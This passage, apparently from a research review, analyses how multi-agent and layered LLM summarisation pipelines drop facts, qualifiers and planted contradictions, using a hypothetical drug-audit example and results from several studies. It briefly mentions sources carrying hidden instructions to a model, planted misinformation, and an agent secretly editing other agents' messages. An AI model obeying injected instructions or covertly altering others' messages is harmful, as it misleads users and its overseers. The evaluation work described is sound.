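Replacing the player did not lower the score, because new players with the full record did as well as one that had played every round. Writing a short note from the full record lowered the score by 0.82 points. Writing each note from the previous one lowered it by another 1.82 points, or 70% of the total loss. That share was 82% for GPT-6 Astra but 40% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a weaker model.

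Choosing the games with the largest losses probably exaggerates the benefit of using the full record, since some of the low scores will have been bad luck. But using the full record on all 56 games still recovered 61% of GPT-6.1 Sol's loss. Telling the model to keep a structured list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open barely helped, but raising the limit to 1,500 characters increased the score on the ten games from 1.65 to 3.83.

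Liu's explanation is that a player can't pass on a rule it hasn't yet worked out, and can't predict which observations a later player will need. The same could happen with an implied contradiction, or with any contradiction whose two halves go to different summarisers. If a hospital log lists 41 patients and nothing else in its group mentions admissions, nothing there marks the number as worth keeping. For hierarchical synthesis, this suggests letting the instance that merges the summaries consult the original documents.

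### Facts lost in discussion

Losses can be larger when several instances respond to one another. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tracked facts through discussions of 1,044 news issues and 710 moral dilemmas from Reddit. They had GPT-5 split the background to each issue into short facts and mark a fact as critical if omitting it could change a reader's judgment. Each instance received some of the facts and a yes-or-no position. They counted a fact as surviving a round if it appeared in at least one instance's response.

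The table gives the share of critical facts that survived on the news issues when every instance could read all the others' responses:

| Model | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 65.9% | 43.5% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 84.9% | 72.7% | 64.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 92.4% | 80.0% | 71.5% |

Dividing each figure by the previous one gives a survival rate per round of 66% to 74% for GPT-4.1, 85% to 89% for Gemini 3 and 87% to 93% for Qwen 3.5. The 70% and 90% in the worked example are therefore within the range real models produce, at least in discussions. But a contribution to a discussion doesn't have to repeat every critical fact, whereas a safety report should contain every decisive one.

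The discussion itself seems to cause most of the loss. Over three rounds without interaction, GPT-4.1 lost 19% of the critical facts on the news issues, compared with 68% in the discussions.

The researchers then asked GPT-5 whether the surviving facts would give a misleading picture of the issue. On the moral dilemmas, it answered yes in 31.0% of cases after the first round, 52.8% after the second and 64.5% after the third. On the news issues, the rate rose from 33.9% to 58.4%. The increase is more informative than any single figure, because these are one model's judgments and they don't show how often it would have called the complete set of facts misleading.

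The surviving facts were also more abstract than the lost ones, averaging 2.73 versus 2.33 on a 1-to-5 scale. If the tarvexin audit followed the same pattern, the count of 23 miscoded admissions would be more likely to be lost than a general remark that auditors had reviewed the trial.

The side experiment on the news issues is close to a planted-contradiction test. GPT-5 wrote misinformation based on each article, and one GPT-4.1 instance received it as evidence, along with a position opposed to the others', while the remaining instances received true facts. After the discussion, 58.9% of the final outputs contained the misinformation, and 37.4% of the other instances had included it in their own conclusions. A claim held by one participant can survive several rounds, even when it is false. But in this experiment one instance argued for the claim throughout, whereas in a hierarchy no instance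 argues for the tarvexin audit after the first summary.

The share of critical facts that survived fell to 19.3% in this experiment. Wan and colleagues compare that with 46.5% in ordinary discussions, but the 46.5% matches their result for the moral dilemmas. The corresponding figure for the news issues is 32.2%, so the misinformation probably did less additional damage than they suggest.

### Keeping the fact without its qualifier

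A summary can keep part of the audit and still lose what makes it decisive. The finding might change like this over three merges:

1. "An audit found that staff had recorded 23 hospital admissions as dizziness or fatigue, so 41 patients on tarvexin had a serious adverse event, not 18."
2. "An audit identified 23 miscoded events in the main trial."
3. "The trial data were independently audited."

After the second merge, a reader can no longer tell whether the correction raised or lowered the number of serious events, and after the third, the audit seems like a reason to trust the trial.

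Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, measured a similar kind of loss in 36 invented workplace scenarios. In each scenario, one model instance condensed a transcript for the next. The transcript contained facts the next instance needed and phrases that limited how it should treat or use information, including hedges such as "not confirmed" and restrictions such as "do not include in the final report". A model judge then gave each fact and phrase 1 if the summary preserved it, 0.75 if it was paraphrased, 0.35 if it was weakened and 0 if it was left out.

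| Model | Qualifying phrases, no strict limit | Qualifying phrases, 25 words | Facts, 25 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.95 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.88 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

With a 25-word limit, 25% to 39% of the phrases disappeared completely, depending on the model, but none of the facts did. That limit is tight for a whole transcript, but a 400-word report on 201 documents has only about two words per document.

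A smaller experiment followed the phrases through three handoffs. When later instances could recall only part of the earlier material, the average score for the phrases fell by 0.38 for GPT-5 mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-32B between the first handoff and the third. When each instance could see everything in the previous summary, the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

A qualifier can survive summarising and still have little effect if its wording is vague. Wang and colleagues gave models a sensitive fact with different warnings and checked whether they revealed it. GPT-5 mini revealed it in 44 of 48 outputs with no warning, 35 with the words "use discretion" and 2 when told the fact was confidential. By analogy, if a merge reduces the auditor's finding to "some data-quality concerns", the next instance may have little reason to change its conclusion. The analogy is limited because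 the study concerns privacy, and only one of its four types of phrase, the hedges, closely resembles the qualifications in a scientific report.

### Whether more words would help

If short summaries lose qualifiers, allowing more words may help. *Rate-distortion Assessment for Hierarchical Content Summarization* (Gong, Sur and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure how much. The method starts with N questions that can be answered from the source text. If k of them can also be answered from a summary, the summary's *distortion* is N − k, and its *rate* is its length in words. Plotting distortion against rate shows how much a model's summaries improve with length.

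The researchers tested this on passages of about 5,000 tokens. GPT-5 nano and GPT-4.1 mini were about as good as larger models at summaries of less than 300 words, but they improved little when given more than 500 words. Asking such a model for a longer summary may therefore not make it include the missing item. The word "hierarchical" in the title refers to levels of detail in the source. The researchers tested single summaries, not summaries of summaries, and did not plant contradictions.

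Their measure can also favour a summary that omits the decisive item. All questions at the same level of detail count equally, so the most efficient summary answers those that need the fewest words. Suppose the safety evidence on tarvexin answers ten questions. Nine need eight words each, and the tenth, about the audit, needs 30. With a limit of 72 words, the highest-scoring summary answers the nine short questions and omits the audit. By this measure it loses only a tenth of the information, although the audit reverses the conclusion. A tester should give the question about the audit much more weight or score it separately.

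### When layers help

Extra layers don't always make a summary worse. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, had five models summarise 50 debates from the European Parliament, with about 25 speeches each. The models wrote some summaries in a single pass. For others, they first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as the issue, the speaker's position, the arguments and any proposals. One version then merged these summaries into a report. Another added a layer that combined all the positions, all the arguments and so on before writing the report. To score a report, a different model extracted the content attributed to each speaker, and a program compared it with the original speech.

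In a single pass, Phi-4 and Gemma 3 entirely omitted many speakers from the middle of a debate. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention had no significant effect on the influence of speaking order in any of the five models, but adding an extra layer of summarising reduced that influence in all of them. The published regression implies that, with that layer, Claude Sonnet 4's similarity score for a speaker halfway through a debate rose from 0.17 to 0.26, while the first speaker's score fell from 0.46 to 0.38.

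The simpler version, with a single merge, worked less well. By the same calculation, it raised Phi-4's score for the last speaker from 0.19 to 0.55 but left the score for the middle at 0.08, so the model's bias towards the last speakers grew.

These results are compatible with the survival formula. An additional layer adds another chance to lose the item, but if it makes each step easier, the individual survival rates can rise enough to compensate. A speech also has no competition in the first layer, because the model summarises it alone. A system that starts by merging ten tarvexin documents gives the audit no such protection. (A system could also avoid merging prose and combine each document's verdict on a claim instead.)

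How the system divides the text may matter as much as the number of layers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an earlier study by Ravaut and colleagues, in which hierarchical summarising improved summaries of scientific papers, which have a standard structure, but worsened summaries in every other field tested. The fixed headings gave the parliamentary debates a comparable structure. For the debates, the researchers measured how well the summaries represented each speaker, not whether a lone dissenting speech survived, so the results don't show whether such headings would protect one audit among 200 reports that agree.

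## What happens when the documents are divided among workers

A system that divides documents among workers may send the documents needed to detect a contradiction to different workers. Suppose one worker reads a hospital log that lists 41 tarvexin patients admitted during the trial, and another reads the protocol, which counts every admission as a serious adverse event. Neither document is wrong, but together they contradict the reported figure of 18 serious adverse events, and neither worker has both.

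This problem affects the auditor's report less, because the report states the conflict outright and 200 other documents repeat the figure it disputes. A worker that reads the audit in a group of ten will also read nine reports that contradict it. Dividing the work does the most harm when a contradiction depends on two passages that each appear only once.

### Where two statements meet

Both statements have to survive until the first merge that receives them both. If the earlier hierarchy of 10,000 documents and four merges groups the documents at random, ten at a time, each document shares its first group with 9 of the other 9,999. Another 90 join it at the second merge, 900 at the third and 9,000 at the last.

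| Merge where the two meet | Share of pairs | Both arrive, at 90% survival per merge | Both arrive, at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Second | 0.9% | 81% | 49% |
| Third | 9% | 66% | 24% |
| Last | 90% | 53% | 12% |

About 90% of pairs meet only at the last merge. Each statement has already been through three merges by then, so if each merge keeps a statement 90% of the time, both reach the last merge in 0.9³ × 0.9³, or 53%, of those cases. The last merge still has to connect the two statements and report the conflict. The 201 tarvexin documents need three merges, including the last. About half of their pairs meet only at the last merge, and both statements reach it in 66% of those cases.

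Once a merge drops one of the statements, later reasoning cannot restore the contradiction. *Global Coherence* (Heng, 2026) proves a more general result, that if two situations produce the same input but require different answers, no method that uses only that input can be right in both. In one experiment, a model had to work out the current state of a setting that three teams had changed. It solved all 40 tasks when its input included the deciding event. Without the event, it solved 12 to 17, about what guessing among three answers would give, even with longer reasoning, voting or separate roles. Adding one sentence that stated the event brought the score back to 40.

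The same limit applies to a merger, which cannot tell a planted run from a clean control if it receives the same summaries in both. But when the participants' combined inputs do contain the missing information, Heng classes the failure as one of "protocol", meaning what the participants pass on to each other. The tarvexin workers together have both documents, the log and the protocol, so better rules about what to pass on could preserve the contradiction.

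The merger also has to compare enough records at once, because comparing the hospital log, the protocol and a trial report two at a time would not reveal the conflict. In another of Heng's experiments, several agents linked terms from different technical vocabularies. In 9 of 40 tasks, a chain of plausible links equated two distinct terms from the same vocabulary. Checking the agents' work in pairs caught none of these errors, but checking the whole network removed all nine.

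### Fukui's experiment

Fukui (2026), in *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint*, measured how many contradictions a system misses when it divides a document among workers. The study, from May 2026, used four documents: a fund prospectus, a software licence and development agreement, and specifications for a clinical platform and a cloud service. Fukui planted four contradictions in each, sixteen in all, with the two halves in distant sections. In the licence agreement, for example, one clause sends all disputes to arbitration, while another sends disputes over termination to the Tokyo District Court. (A lawyer might read that as an ordinary exception.)

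In one condition, a single model instance read the whole document and wrote a review. In the other, five workers each reviewed a fixed, non-overlapping set of sections, and the system combined their reviews into one report. Fukui did not tell the workers that the document had been divided. Each document also had a control version without planted contradictions. A separate model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had the answer key and judged whether each report identified each contradiction.

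Fukui calls the share of detection lost the *cliff depth ratio*:

CDR = 1 − (detection rate with workers / detection rate with one reader)

Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning found 77.5% of the contradictions as a single reader and 13.8% when the documents were divided among workers. Its ratio is 1 − 13.8/77.5, or 82%, where 0% means no loss and 100% means the workers found nothing.

There were ten configurations because one of the nine models was run in two settings. Each configuration's detection rates come from 40 runs, which gave it 160 chances to find a contradiction, and its false-alarm figures come from 24 clean runs.

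| Configuration | Found by one reader | Found with workers | Cliff depth ratio | False alarms with workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 79.4% | 5.6% | 93% | 1% |
| Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 2.5% | 97% | 1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 66.2% | 5.6% | 92% | 4% |
| Opus 4.7, reasoning off | 77.5% | 13.8% | 82% | 6% |
| Opus 4.7, reasoning on | 76.9% | 26.2% | 66% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.9% | 1.2% | 98% | 3% |
| Grok-4 | 78.8% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
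| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.4% | 1.9% | 97% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61.9% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Llama rarely found the contradictions even as a single reader, so its ratio means little. In the other nine configurations, detection fell from 62–79% with one reader to 0–26% when the documents were divided among workers.

The false-alarm column understates how often clean documents produced false alarms, because it counts each run as four checks. Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning raised a false alarm in 6 of 24 runs on clean documents, or 25%. The judge also appears to have checked the reports on clean documents only for the four contradictions that Fukui had removed. If so, other invented contradictions would not have counted as false alarms.

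### Is the loss structural?

Fukui concludes that dividing the document causes the loss and that better models will not close the gap. The size and consistency of the effect support the first claim, since detection fell sharply in eight models from five developers. A stricter threshold for reporting doesn't explain the drop. Even if Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning, as a single reader, had raised false alarms on half of the clean checks, its d′ would still have been higher than it was with workers.

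The test used only 16 contradictions, and repeated runs on the same contradiction are not independent. If the correlation between those runs (ρ) is 0.5, the 160 judgments would carry about as much information as 29 independent ones. For the same model, the 95% intervals would then be about 60% to 89% with one reader and 5% to 31% with workers. These intervals are still far apart, so the small set limits how widely the result applies more than it casts doubt on the drop.

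A more serious problem is that the section labels did not match the documents. Fukui had reused labels from an earlier study's software that named the sections of a generic technical specification. Fukui discovered and disclosed this before submitting the paper, then reran part of the experiment, having decided beforehand how to interpret the outcome. The rerun used Opus 4.7 without extended reasoning, two of the four documents and corrected labels. Detection fell from 70 of 80 with one reader to 12 of 80 with workers, a relative drop of 83%. The wrong labels therefore can't account for most of the loss, at least in that model.

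The account of the re-run is inconsistent, though. Fukui reports verifying that the halves of all eight contradictions went to different workers. But Fukui also says that the corrected labels can put both halves with one worker, to explain why workers found 10 of 40 in one document and 2 of 40 in the other. If that happened, some of the 12 detections came from workers who had both halves, and the loss for properly divided contradictions was even larger.

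The re-run doesn't address the group setting. Fukui describes workers who review their sections independently, but the transcripts show them in conversation, debating the group's power imbalances and whether they had been fair to an absent member called Emma. The setting resembles the one in *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (Fukui, 2026), where five instances with names and personalities talked for 15 turns and also wrote private monologues. In one condition of that study, Emma secretly edited the others' messages. The group setting, as well as the missing half of the document, may therefore have distracted the workers in the May study.

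The earlier study offers some evidence that conversation alone doesn't cause the loss. Groups of Sonnet 4.5 instances reviewed a software specification in which one paragraph required data processing both in real time and once every 24 hours. Fukui scored this contradiction as detected in 99.2% of 125 runs. But the scoring relied on keywords, and at least one keyword also appeared in all 60 clean runs. Words associated with this contradiction were about six times as common in the planted runs, so the models probably noticed it often, but the 99.2% figure is unreliable.

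One transcript complicates the explanation that no worker saw enough of the document. In a private note, an Opus 4.7 instance wrote that the licence agreement favoured one party, and that this became clear only on comparing five of its sections. The instance evidently knew something about all five. Fukui goes too far in treating the note as proof that the model had seen the contradictions and failed to report them, because a reader can notice that a contract is one-sided without noticing that two of its clauses cannot both apply.

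The scoring may also have understated the workers' performance. The judge saw only the first 8,000 characters of each report, or roughly 1,300 words. A report built from five reviews could easily be longer than one reader's review, and any contradiction named only after the cut-off would count as missed. Scoring the complete reports would show how much the cut-off affected the results.

Finally, no instance in the divided condition could reread the whole document before the report was finished. The experiment therefore tests only systems in which the report depends entirely on what the workers say about their own sections. For those systems, the evidence of a large loss is good, although it comes from a single author and needs independent replication. The claim that better models can't close the gap has weaker support, because with workers, Sonnet 4.5 found 5.6% of the contradictions and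 Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning found 26%. A model that passed on more of the relevant clauses could presumably do better.

A control in which five workers shared a conversation and each had the whole document would separate the effect of dividing the document from the effect of working in a group.

Dividing the material lowers scores less on ordinary questions. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) tested Sonnet 4.5 on 817 questions about documents of at least 100 pages. The model scored 0.204 when it received the whole document and 0.193 when it answered from chunks of up to 100 pages and then merged the answers. However, the documents averaged 121 pages, so many would have made only two chunks. The merging step also could not recover evidence missing from every chunk's answer.

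### The inference about alignment training

From Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 to its Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning, the miss rate with workers fell from 94% to 74%, while the false alarm rate rose from 1% to 9%. Fukui interprets this as a falling threshold for reporting (c) and links it to stronger alignment training, which trains a model to behave as its developer intends.

This interpretation rests on a signal-detection analysis that Fukui developed after seeing the results, and the study did not measure alignment training. The models also differ in other ways, and the last step in the series is the same model with extended reasoning switched on. The threshold rose from 1.86 to 2.03 between Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6, rather than falling at every step. Fukui presents the link as a pattern, not proof of a cause, and newer models may be more willing to report a suspected problem for some other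 reason.

### Settling conflicts by confidence

Some systems are designed to handle disagreement among workers. *LLM×MapReduce* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) splits a long text into chunks and has a model return a record for each one with four fields: the relevant facts, the reasoning, an answer to the user's question, and a confidence score out of 5. If a chunk seems to have nothing relevant, the answer is "NO INFORMATION" and later stages ignore it. If the records don't fit in one context window, the system compresses groups of them into new records with the same fields. A final step combines the remaining records into one answer.

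Scores from different workers are comparable only if the workers use the same scale, so the prompt includes an example. In the example text, Jerry is 18, can swim and wants to be an athlete. "Jerry can swim" gets 5 points, "Jerry will become an athlete in the future" gets 3.5 and "Jerry can play chess" gets 0.

With Llama 3 70B, which could read only 8,000 tokens at a time, the system averaged 68.7 on a set of long-text tasks. LongAgent, an earlier system that also divides the text, averaged 53.8. Removing the confidence examples lowered the average on the English-language tasks only from 41.2 to 39.2, while removing the structured fields as well lowered it to 25.9. These tasks don't measure whether the system discloses a planted contradiction.

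Here is how the tarvexin documents might come out if each were one chunk:

| | Trial report | Auditor's report | Hospital log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 18 patients on tarvexin and 17 on placebo had a serious adverse event | Staff recorded 23 admissions as dizziness or fatigue | Hospitals admitted 41 patients on tarvexin |
| Answer | Tarvexin is safe | Tarvexin may be less safe than reported | NO INFORMATION |
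| Confidence | 5 | 3 | None |

The log drops out immediately because it doesn't mention safety. The audit scores lower than the trial report because its answer is an inference. Confidence here measures how directly a chunk supports an answer, so a plainly worded false report could also get a 5.

If the system then combines the audit's record with nine others that list the drug as safe, the compressed record has only one answer field, which will probably contain "safe". The 23 admissions could survive in the facts field, so the final step might still correct the answer. But that step is designed to resolve the conflict, so even a correct answer might not disclose that the sources disagreed.

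According to Zhou and colleagues, LongAgent's leader sorts the workers' answers into groups and picks one representative from each at random, which helps when a single document contradicts the rest. The audit's answer would form its own group and count as much as the answer from the other 200 documents. LongAgent also has workers process their chunks again when answers conflict. Zhou and colleagues dropped this step, which made their system faster. They also warn that picking representatives at random can lose important evidence.

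*ToM* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds on LLM×MapReduce by grouping sections with similar content before merging them. This could bring the two halves of a contradiction together early, before repeated merging can drop either one. It would work best for passages on the same subject, and less well for a hospital log and a trial protocol. To reduce computation, the system can also keep only the chunks that best match the question, which might exclude the log.

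At each merge, ToM uses confidence scores to resolve conflicts or reach a consensus. Without the scores, its accuracy on 100 multiple-choice questions fell from 85% to 78%. Again, the test measures whether the system chooses the right answer, and a system designed to reach consensus may remove disagreement that the user needs to know about.

### Giving the merger access to the sources

*SPD-RAG* (Akay, Kartal and colleagues, 2026) assigns each document its own worker. A coordinator lists the facts to look for, each worker searches its document for them, and a merger combines the findings. On 102 questions averaging about 11 documents each, the system scored 58.1 out of 100, compared with 68.0 for a single model that read all the documents. The workers used a cheaper model than the one that read everything, so dividing the documents may not explain the whole gap.

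On the 15 comparison questions, the two scores were nearly equal, at 42.2 and 42.7. On the 11 that needed a chain of reasoning, SPD-RAG scored 44.1 against 60.9. These are small groups, but the pattern makes sense. If the coordinator asks every worker for the number of serious adverse events, both 18 and 41 can reach the merger. But the coordinator can't see the documents, so it would have to think to ask for hospital admissions without knowing the log exists.

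The merger is instructed to keep exact numbers and caveats, and to include a repeated fact only once. Removing repeats could help the audit by reducing 200 statements of the same figure to one. But the instructions don't cover conflicting findings. Akay and colleagues report adopting Ou and Lapata's method of replacing intermediate summaries with relevant source text, but the published merging prompt has a place only for the workers' findings.

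Other systems check the workers' results without giving the merger the documents. In *Min-Cost Flow Routing for Evidence Assembly in Long Multimodal Documents* (2026), a reconciliation step compares the workers' answers, but only the workers see the documents' contents. In *A-MapReduce* (2026), a manager can order another round of work when results are incomplete, but it does not appear that two conflicting entries in a complete table would trigger one.

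The shared-notes system in *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* comes closer, because an instance can follow another's note back to the original text. In one run, eight instances of Claude-5-Sonnet reviewed documentation for JAX, a programming library. Two copies of a guide disagreed about whether a compatibility period counted releases of JAX or of jaxlib, a related package. One instance summarised the first copy in its notes. Another instance, which was reading the second copy, received those notes at step 71 and reached the conflicting passage at step 78. It then opened the original passage and recorded the contradiction. Seven of the eight final answers included the contradiction, but an instance working alone missed it.

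Being able to reopen a document helps only if something prompts the instance to do so. The connection between the two JAX passages was easy to find because they covered the same subject in nearly the same words. If a note described the tarvexin hospital log only as "admissions data," the instance might never reopen the log and find the 41 patients.

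## What raises or lowers the reporting of a lone contradiction

Designers can try to protect a finding like the tarvexin audit by changing how a system stores the claims it reads, how it merges them, or what its report must contain. Researchers have rarely tested such changes with planted contradictions. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, but one can also work through the published rules by hand to see how they would affect a lone document.

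### Storing claims before writing

A model that writes straight from 201 documents decides what matters as it writes. A system can instead extract claims into a fixed format, as LLM×MapReduce does, and combine them before any model writes prose. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tested a version of this on film reviews. Their method has four steps:

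1. A model scores each review from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive) on seven aspects, such as plot, script and visuals. Aspects that the critic doesn't mention stay blank.
2. A program considers all 128 ways of calling the seven aspects good or bad. It picks the combination with the smallest total distance from the critics' scores.
3. A model turns each of the seven verdicts into a sentence, such as "The script lacks depth and coherence."
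4. A model combines the sentences into a paragraph.

The test covered 914 films with an average of 94 short reviews each. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 on several criteria, including how clearly they expressed disagreement between critics. In the comparison condition, the model read all the reviews and had to cover the full range of opinions.

| Model | Disagreement score, written from the reviews | Disagreement score, belief-level aggregation |
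|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The two Llama models improved greatly, partly because they had often failed at the original task. For one film, both wrote about code instead of summarising the reviews. The Qwen models changed little, and GPT-5 did worse.

When critics' scores are all 0 or 1, the formula in Aghaebe and colleagues' second step amounts to a majority vote, although they present the step as a compromise that avoids simple majority voting. The total distance is a sum over aspects, so the program can choose the verdict on each aspect separately. If nine critics like the script and one dislikes it, calling it good adds 1 to the total and calling it bad adds 9. The program therefore calls it good, as it would if all ten critics had liked it, and gives a mixed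 verdict only when the critics are evenly split.

The summaries probably scored well on disagreement because they contrast one aspect with another. One summary's line that "strong performances and visuals cannot compensate for an underdeveloped plot" sounds like a divided verdict but doesn't show that any two critics disagreed.

For the safety of tarvexin, the method would store the same verdict for the 200 reports with or without the audit. The model that writes the summary could not disclose the audit, because no information about it would remain.

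The general theory allows other ways of combining the distances. For a single aspect, the program could minimise the largest distance from any one document instead of the total. One dissenting document would then produce a tie, and the system would mark the claim as contested. However, one misread document would have the same effect, a problem ConflictScore also has with large collections. A simpler fix would be to store the count for each side and the names of the dissenting sources, which would add one line per claim.

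The published scores don't show how often the method invents disagreement, because they average over all the films. About 40% of the films had reviews that openly disagreed on at least one aspect, and the rest could have served as rough controls.

### SCEPTER's contradiction rule

Bâra and Oprea (2026), in *Too much evidence, too little time*, keep opposing claims apart when merging. Their system, SCEPTER, which they published in July 2026, takes a description of a patient, searches PubMed and recommends what to do. A model extracts short claims from the abstracts and labels each with its study design and the relation it describes, such as "increases", "decreases" or "no effect". SCEPTER then measures how similar the wording of two claims is, from 0 (no words in common) to 1 (identical). It reports a contradiction if two conditions hold:

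- the similarity is at least 0.5 but less than 0.8;
- the relations are opposed, as "increases" is to "decreases" or "no effect".

SCEPTER treats pairs below 0.5 as being about different topics and pairs at 0.8 or above as duplicates.

Take one claim from a trial report and one from the audit:

- "Tarvexin has no effect on serious adverse events" (no effect)
- "Tarvexin increases serious adverse events" (increases)

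The first has eight words, the second has five, and they share four. If every word counted equally, their similarity would be 4/√(8 × 5), or 0.63. The relations are opposed, so SCEPTER would report a contradiction.

But the system uses TF-IDF, which gives rarer words more weight, and calculates the weights from all the extracted claims. Suppose those claims are 200 copies of the first sentence and one of the second. With the default formula in scikit-learn, the library SCEPTER uses, a word that appears in every claim has a weight of 1, and "increases" has a weight of about 5.6. The similarity falls to 0.24, and SCEPTER misses the contradiction. With nine copies, the similarity is 0.40, which is still too low. A lone contradiction in a large collection on one subject is close to the worst case for this rule. The rule would do better with SCEPTER's usual mix of about 69 claims on several subjects,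 because the words the two claims share would be rarer.

The upper limit can also cause errors. "Tarvexin increases serious adverse events in adults" and "Tarvexin decreases serious adverse events in adults" share six of their seven words. With equal weights, their similarity is 0.86, so SCEPTER would treat them as duplicates without checking whether they conflict. It would keep the higher-scoring claim and list both papers as its sources, so one paper would appear to support a claim it contradicts.

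The rule also depends on the audit stating its conclusion. The sentence "Staff recorded 23 hospital admissions as dizziness or fatigue" shares no words with the trial report's claim, so their similarity is 0.

Bâra and Oprea ran SCEPTER on 150 cases from student counselling. It found an average of six contradictory pairs per case, but they don't report how many were real or how many it missed. In one case, a stricter relevance filter cut the number of papers from 78 to 46 but raised the number of contradictory pairs found from one to eight. They attribute the increase to the remaining papers being closer in topic.

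### What the report must contain

SCEPTER gives the contradictions it finds to the model that writes the report and requires a section called "Contested evidence" that explains how differences between the studies might account for them. A specific requirement like this may work better than a general request to mention conflicts, just as the more specific verification prompts worked better in DRNoise.

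Five psychologists rated SCEPTER's presentation of contradictions 4.9 out of 5 for usefulness, but they couldn't rate contradictions that the system left out. Their average rating of the system's overall usefulness rose from 2.1 to 4.3 when the researchers added relevance filtering, duplicate removal and contradiction detection at once, so it isn't clear how much contradiction detection contributed.

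Requiring a contradictions section makes the report longer and may lead the model to list something just to fill it. A tester should use the same template on the clean controls and allow the model to write "None found".

A report may also disclose the contradiction without changing its recommendations. SCEPTER scores claims on relevance to the patient, support in the literature and quality of evidence. A claim can support a recommendation only if no other claim scores at least as high on all three measures and higher on at least one. SCEPTER multiplies the quality score by 0.90 for a randomised trial and 0.60 for an unclassified document. If the audit counted as unclassified and otherwise scored the same as the trial report, its lower quality score would rule it out as support for a recommendation. The final report could then describe the audit under "Contested evidence" and still recommend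 tarvexin.

### Filters that reward agreement

Other systems settle conflicts before writing the answer. In *IterSynth* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a search agent rewrites a running summary after each search, resolving inconsistencies and filtering out noise. *IterSynth* reports better answers than a standard search agent's, but correct answers don't show whether the summary kept any conflicts.

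Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, remove unreliable sources before the final summary. They want website authors to gain more visibility from accurate writing than from manipulation. Their system, TTS, works as follows:

1. It splits the sources at random into two groups, writes a draft summary from each and breaks the drafts into claims.
2. It judges each source on the claims from the other group's draft, so no source can influence the claims it is judged on. A model records whether the source supports, contradicts or doesn't address each claim.
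3. It scores the source by how well its positions match those of the other sources.
4. It discards sources that score below 0.06 and writes a new summary from the rest.

TTS scores each pair of sources by taking the share of claims on which they hold the same position and subtracting the share of matches between their positions on different claims. The subtraction removes agreement that comes from habit, such as contradicting every claim. Two sources that do this always match, even across different claims, so they score 1 − 1 = 0. When Jiang and colleagues added four such sources to a test, a simple majority score ranked a malicious source above the truthful ones, while TTS gave the four sources scores near zero and ranked the truthful sources highest.

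The main tests used about 2,400 questions with seven sources each. Five sources gave the correct answer, one gave a plausible false answer, and one contained hidden instructions to the model. On questions that people had typed into Google, 25.1% of ordinary summaries had the right answer, compared with 72.3% of TTS summaries. On the other dataset, accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.1% with TTS. The correct sources were always in the majority, so these tests don't show how the filter treats a correct source that contradicts the majority.

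Tian, Lu and colleagues (2026; first released October 2025) designed *RGMem* to help chat assistants remember users over many conversations. It stores every fact it extracts, but updates its summary of a topic only after three relevant mentions. On a fifth of the PersonaMem benchmark, it was 65.3% accurate, compared with 53.7% when it updated after every mention.

In one example, the system has six facts about a user's travel plans. Three concern a trip to London and are enough to trigger a summary. A ticket for a London musical, an interest in afternoon tea and a romantic weekend in Paris appear once each. A higher-level summary then includes the musical and the tea, which fit the London theme, but drops Paris. Dropping it is correct because a model had invented the Paris trip. However, the other facts don't contradict that trip, and a real plan to visit Paris would have looked the same.

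RGMem can also address this problem by recording a "correction term" for important facts that don't fit the main pattern. If a user has logged dozens of strength workouts and then mentions rehabilitation for a back injury, the system keeps both. Without the correction term, its accuracy on questions about users' latest preferences fell from 74.1% to 52.6%. But Tian and colleagues use a language model to select which exceptions are important, and an invented injury would look just like a real one.

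### Nine reports and one audit

Suppose nine reports in a collection state that 18 patients on tarvexin had a serious adverse event, and one audit states that 41 did. TTS puts the audit and four of the reports in one group and the other five reports in a second group.

To judge the audit, TTS writes a draft from the second group and breaks it into ten claims. The nine reports support all ten. The audit supports nine and contradicts the figure of 18, so it matches each report on 90% of the claims. Because the reports support every claim, the audit also matches them 90% of the time when TTS compares its position on one claim with their position on a different one. Its score is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, and TTS removes it. Even if the audit contradicted five of the ten claims, its score would be 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

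Suppose that the draft from the audit's group also has ten claims, including its figure of 41. The five reports in the second group all contradict that claim and support the rest. They match the other reports on 100% of claims and on 80% of comparisons between different claims. Each scores 0 with the audit, which brings its average to about 0.18, so it stays. The four reports grouped with the audit also score 0 and drop out, but this makes no difference because the remaining five state the same facts.

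If the audit is false, for example because the auditor counted patients from another trial, the filter has worked. The summary gives the right figure and conclusion, although it doesn't mention the dispute. If the audit is true, every score is the same, so TTS still removes the audit. The summary then gives the wrong figure and calls an unsafe drug safe, with no sign that anyone disagreed.

The other methods would treat the same ten documents like this:

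| Method | What the writing model receives | If the audit is false | If the audit is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-level aggregation | "Tarvexin is safe" | Right conclusion | Wrong conclusion, no warning |
| TTS | Five trial reports | Right conclusion | Wrong conclusion, no warning |
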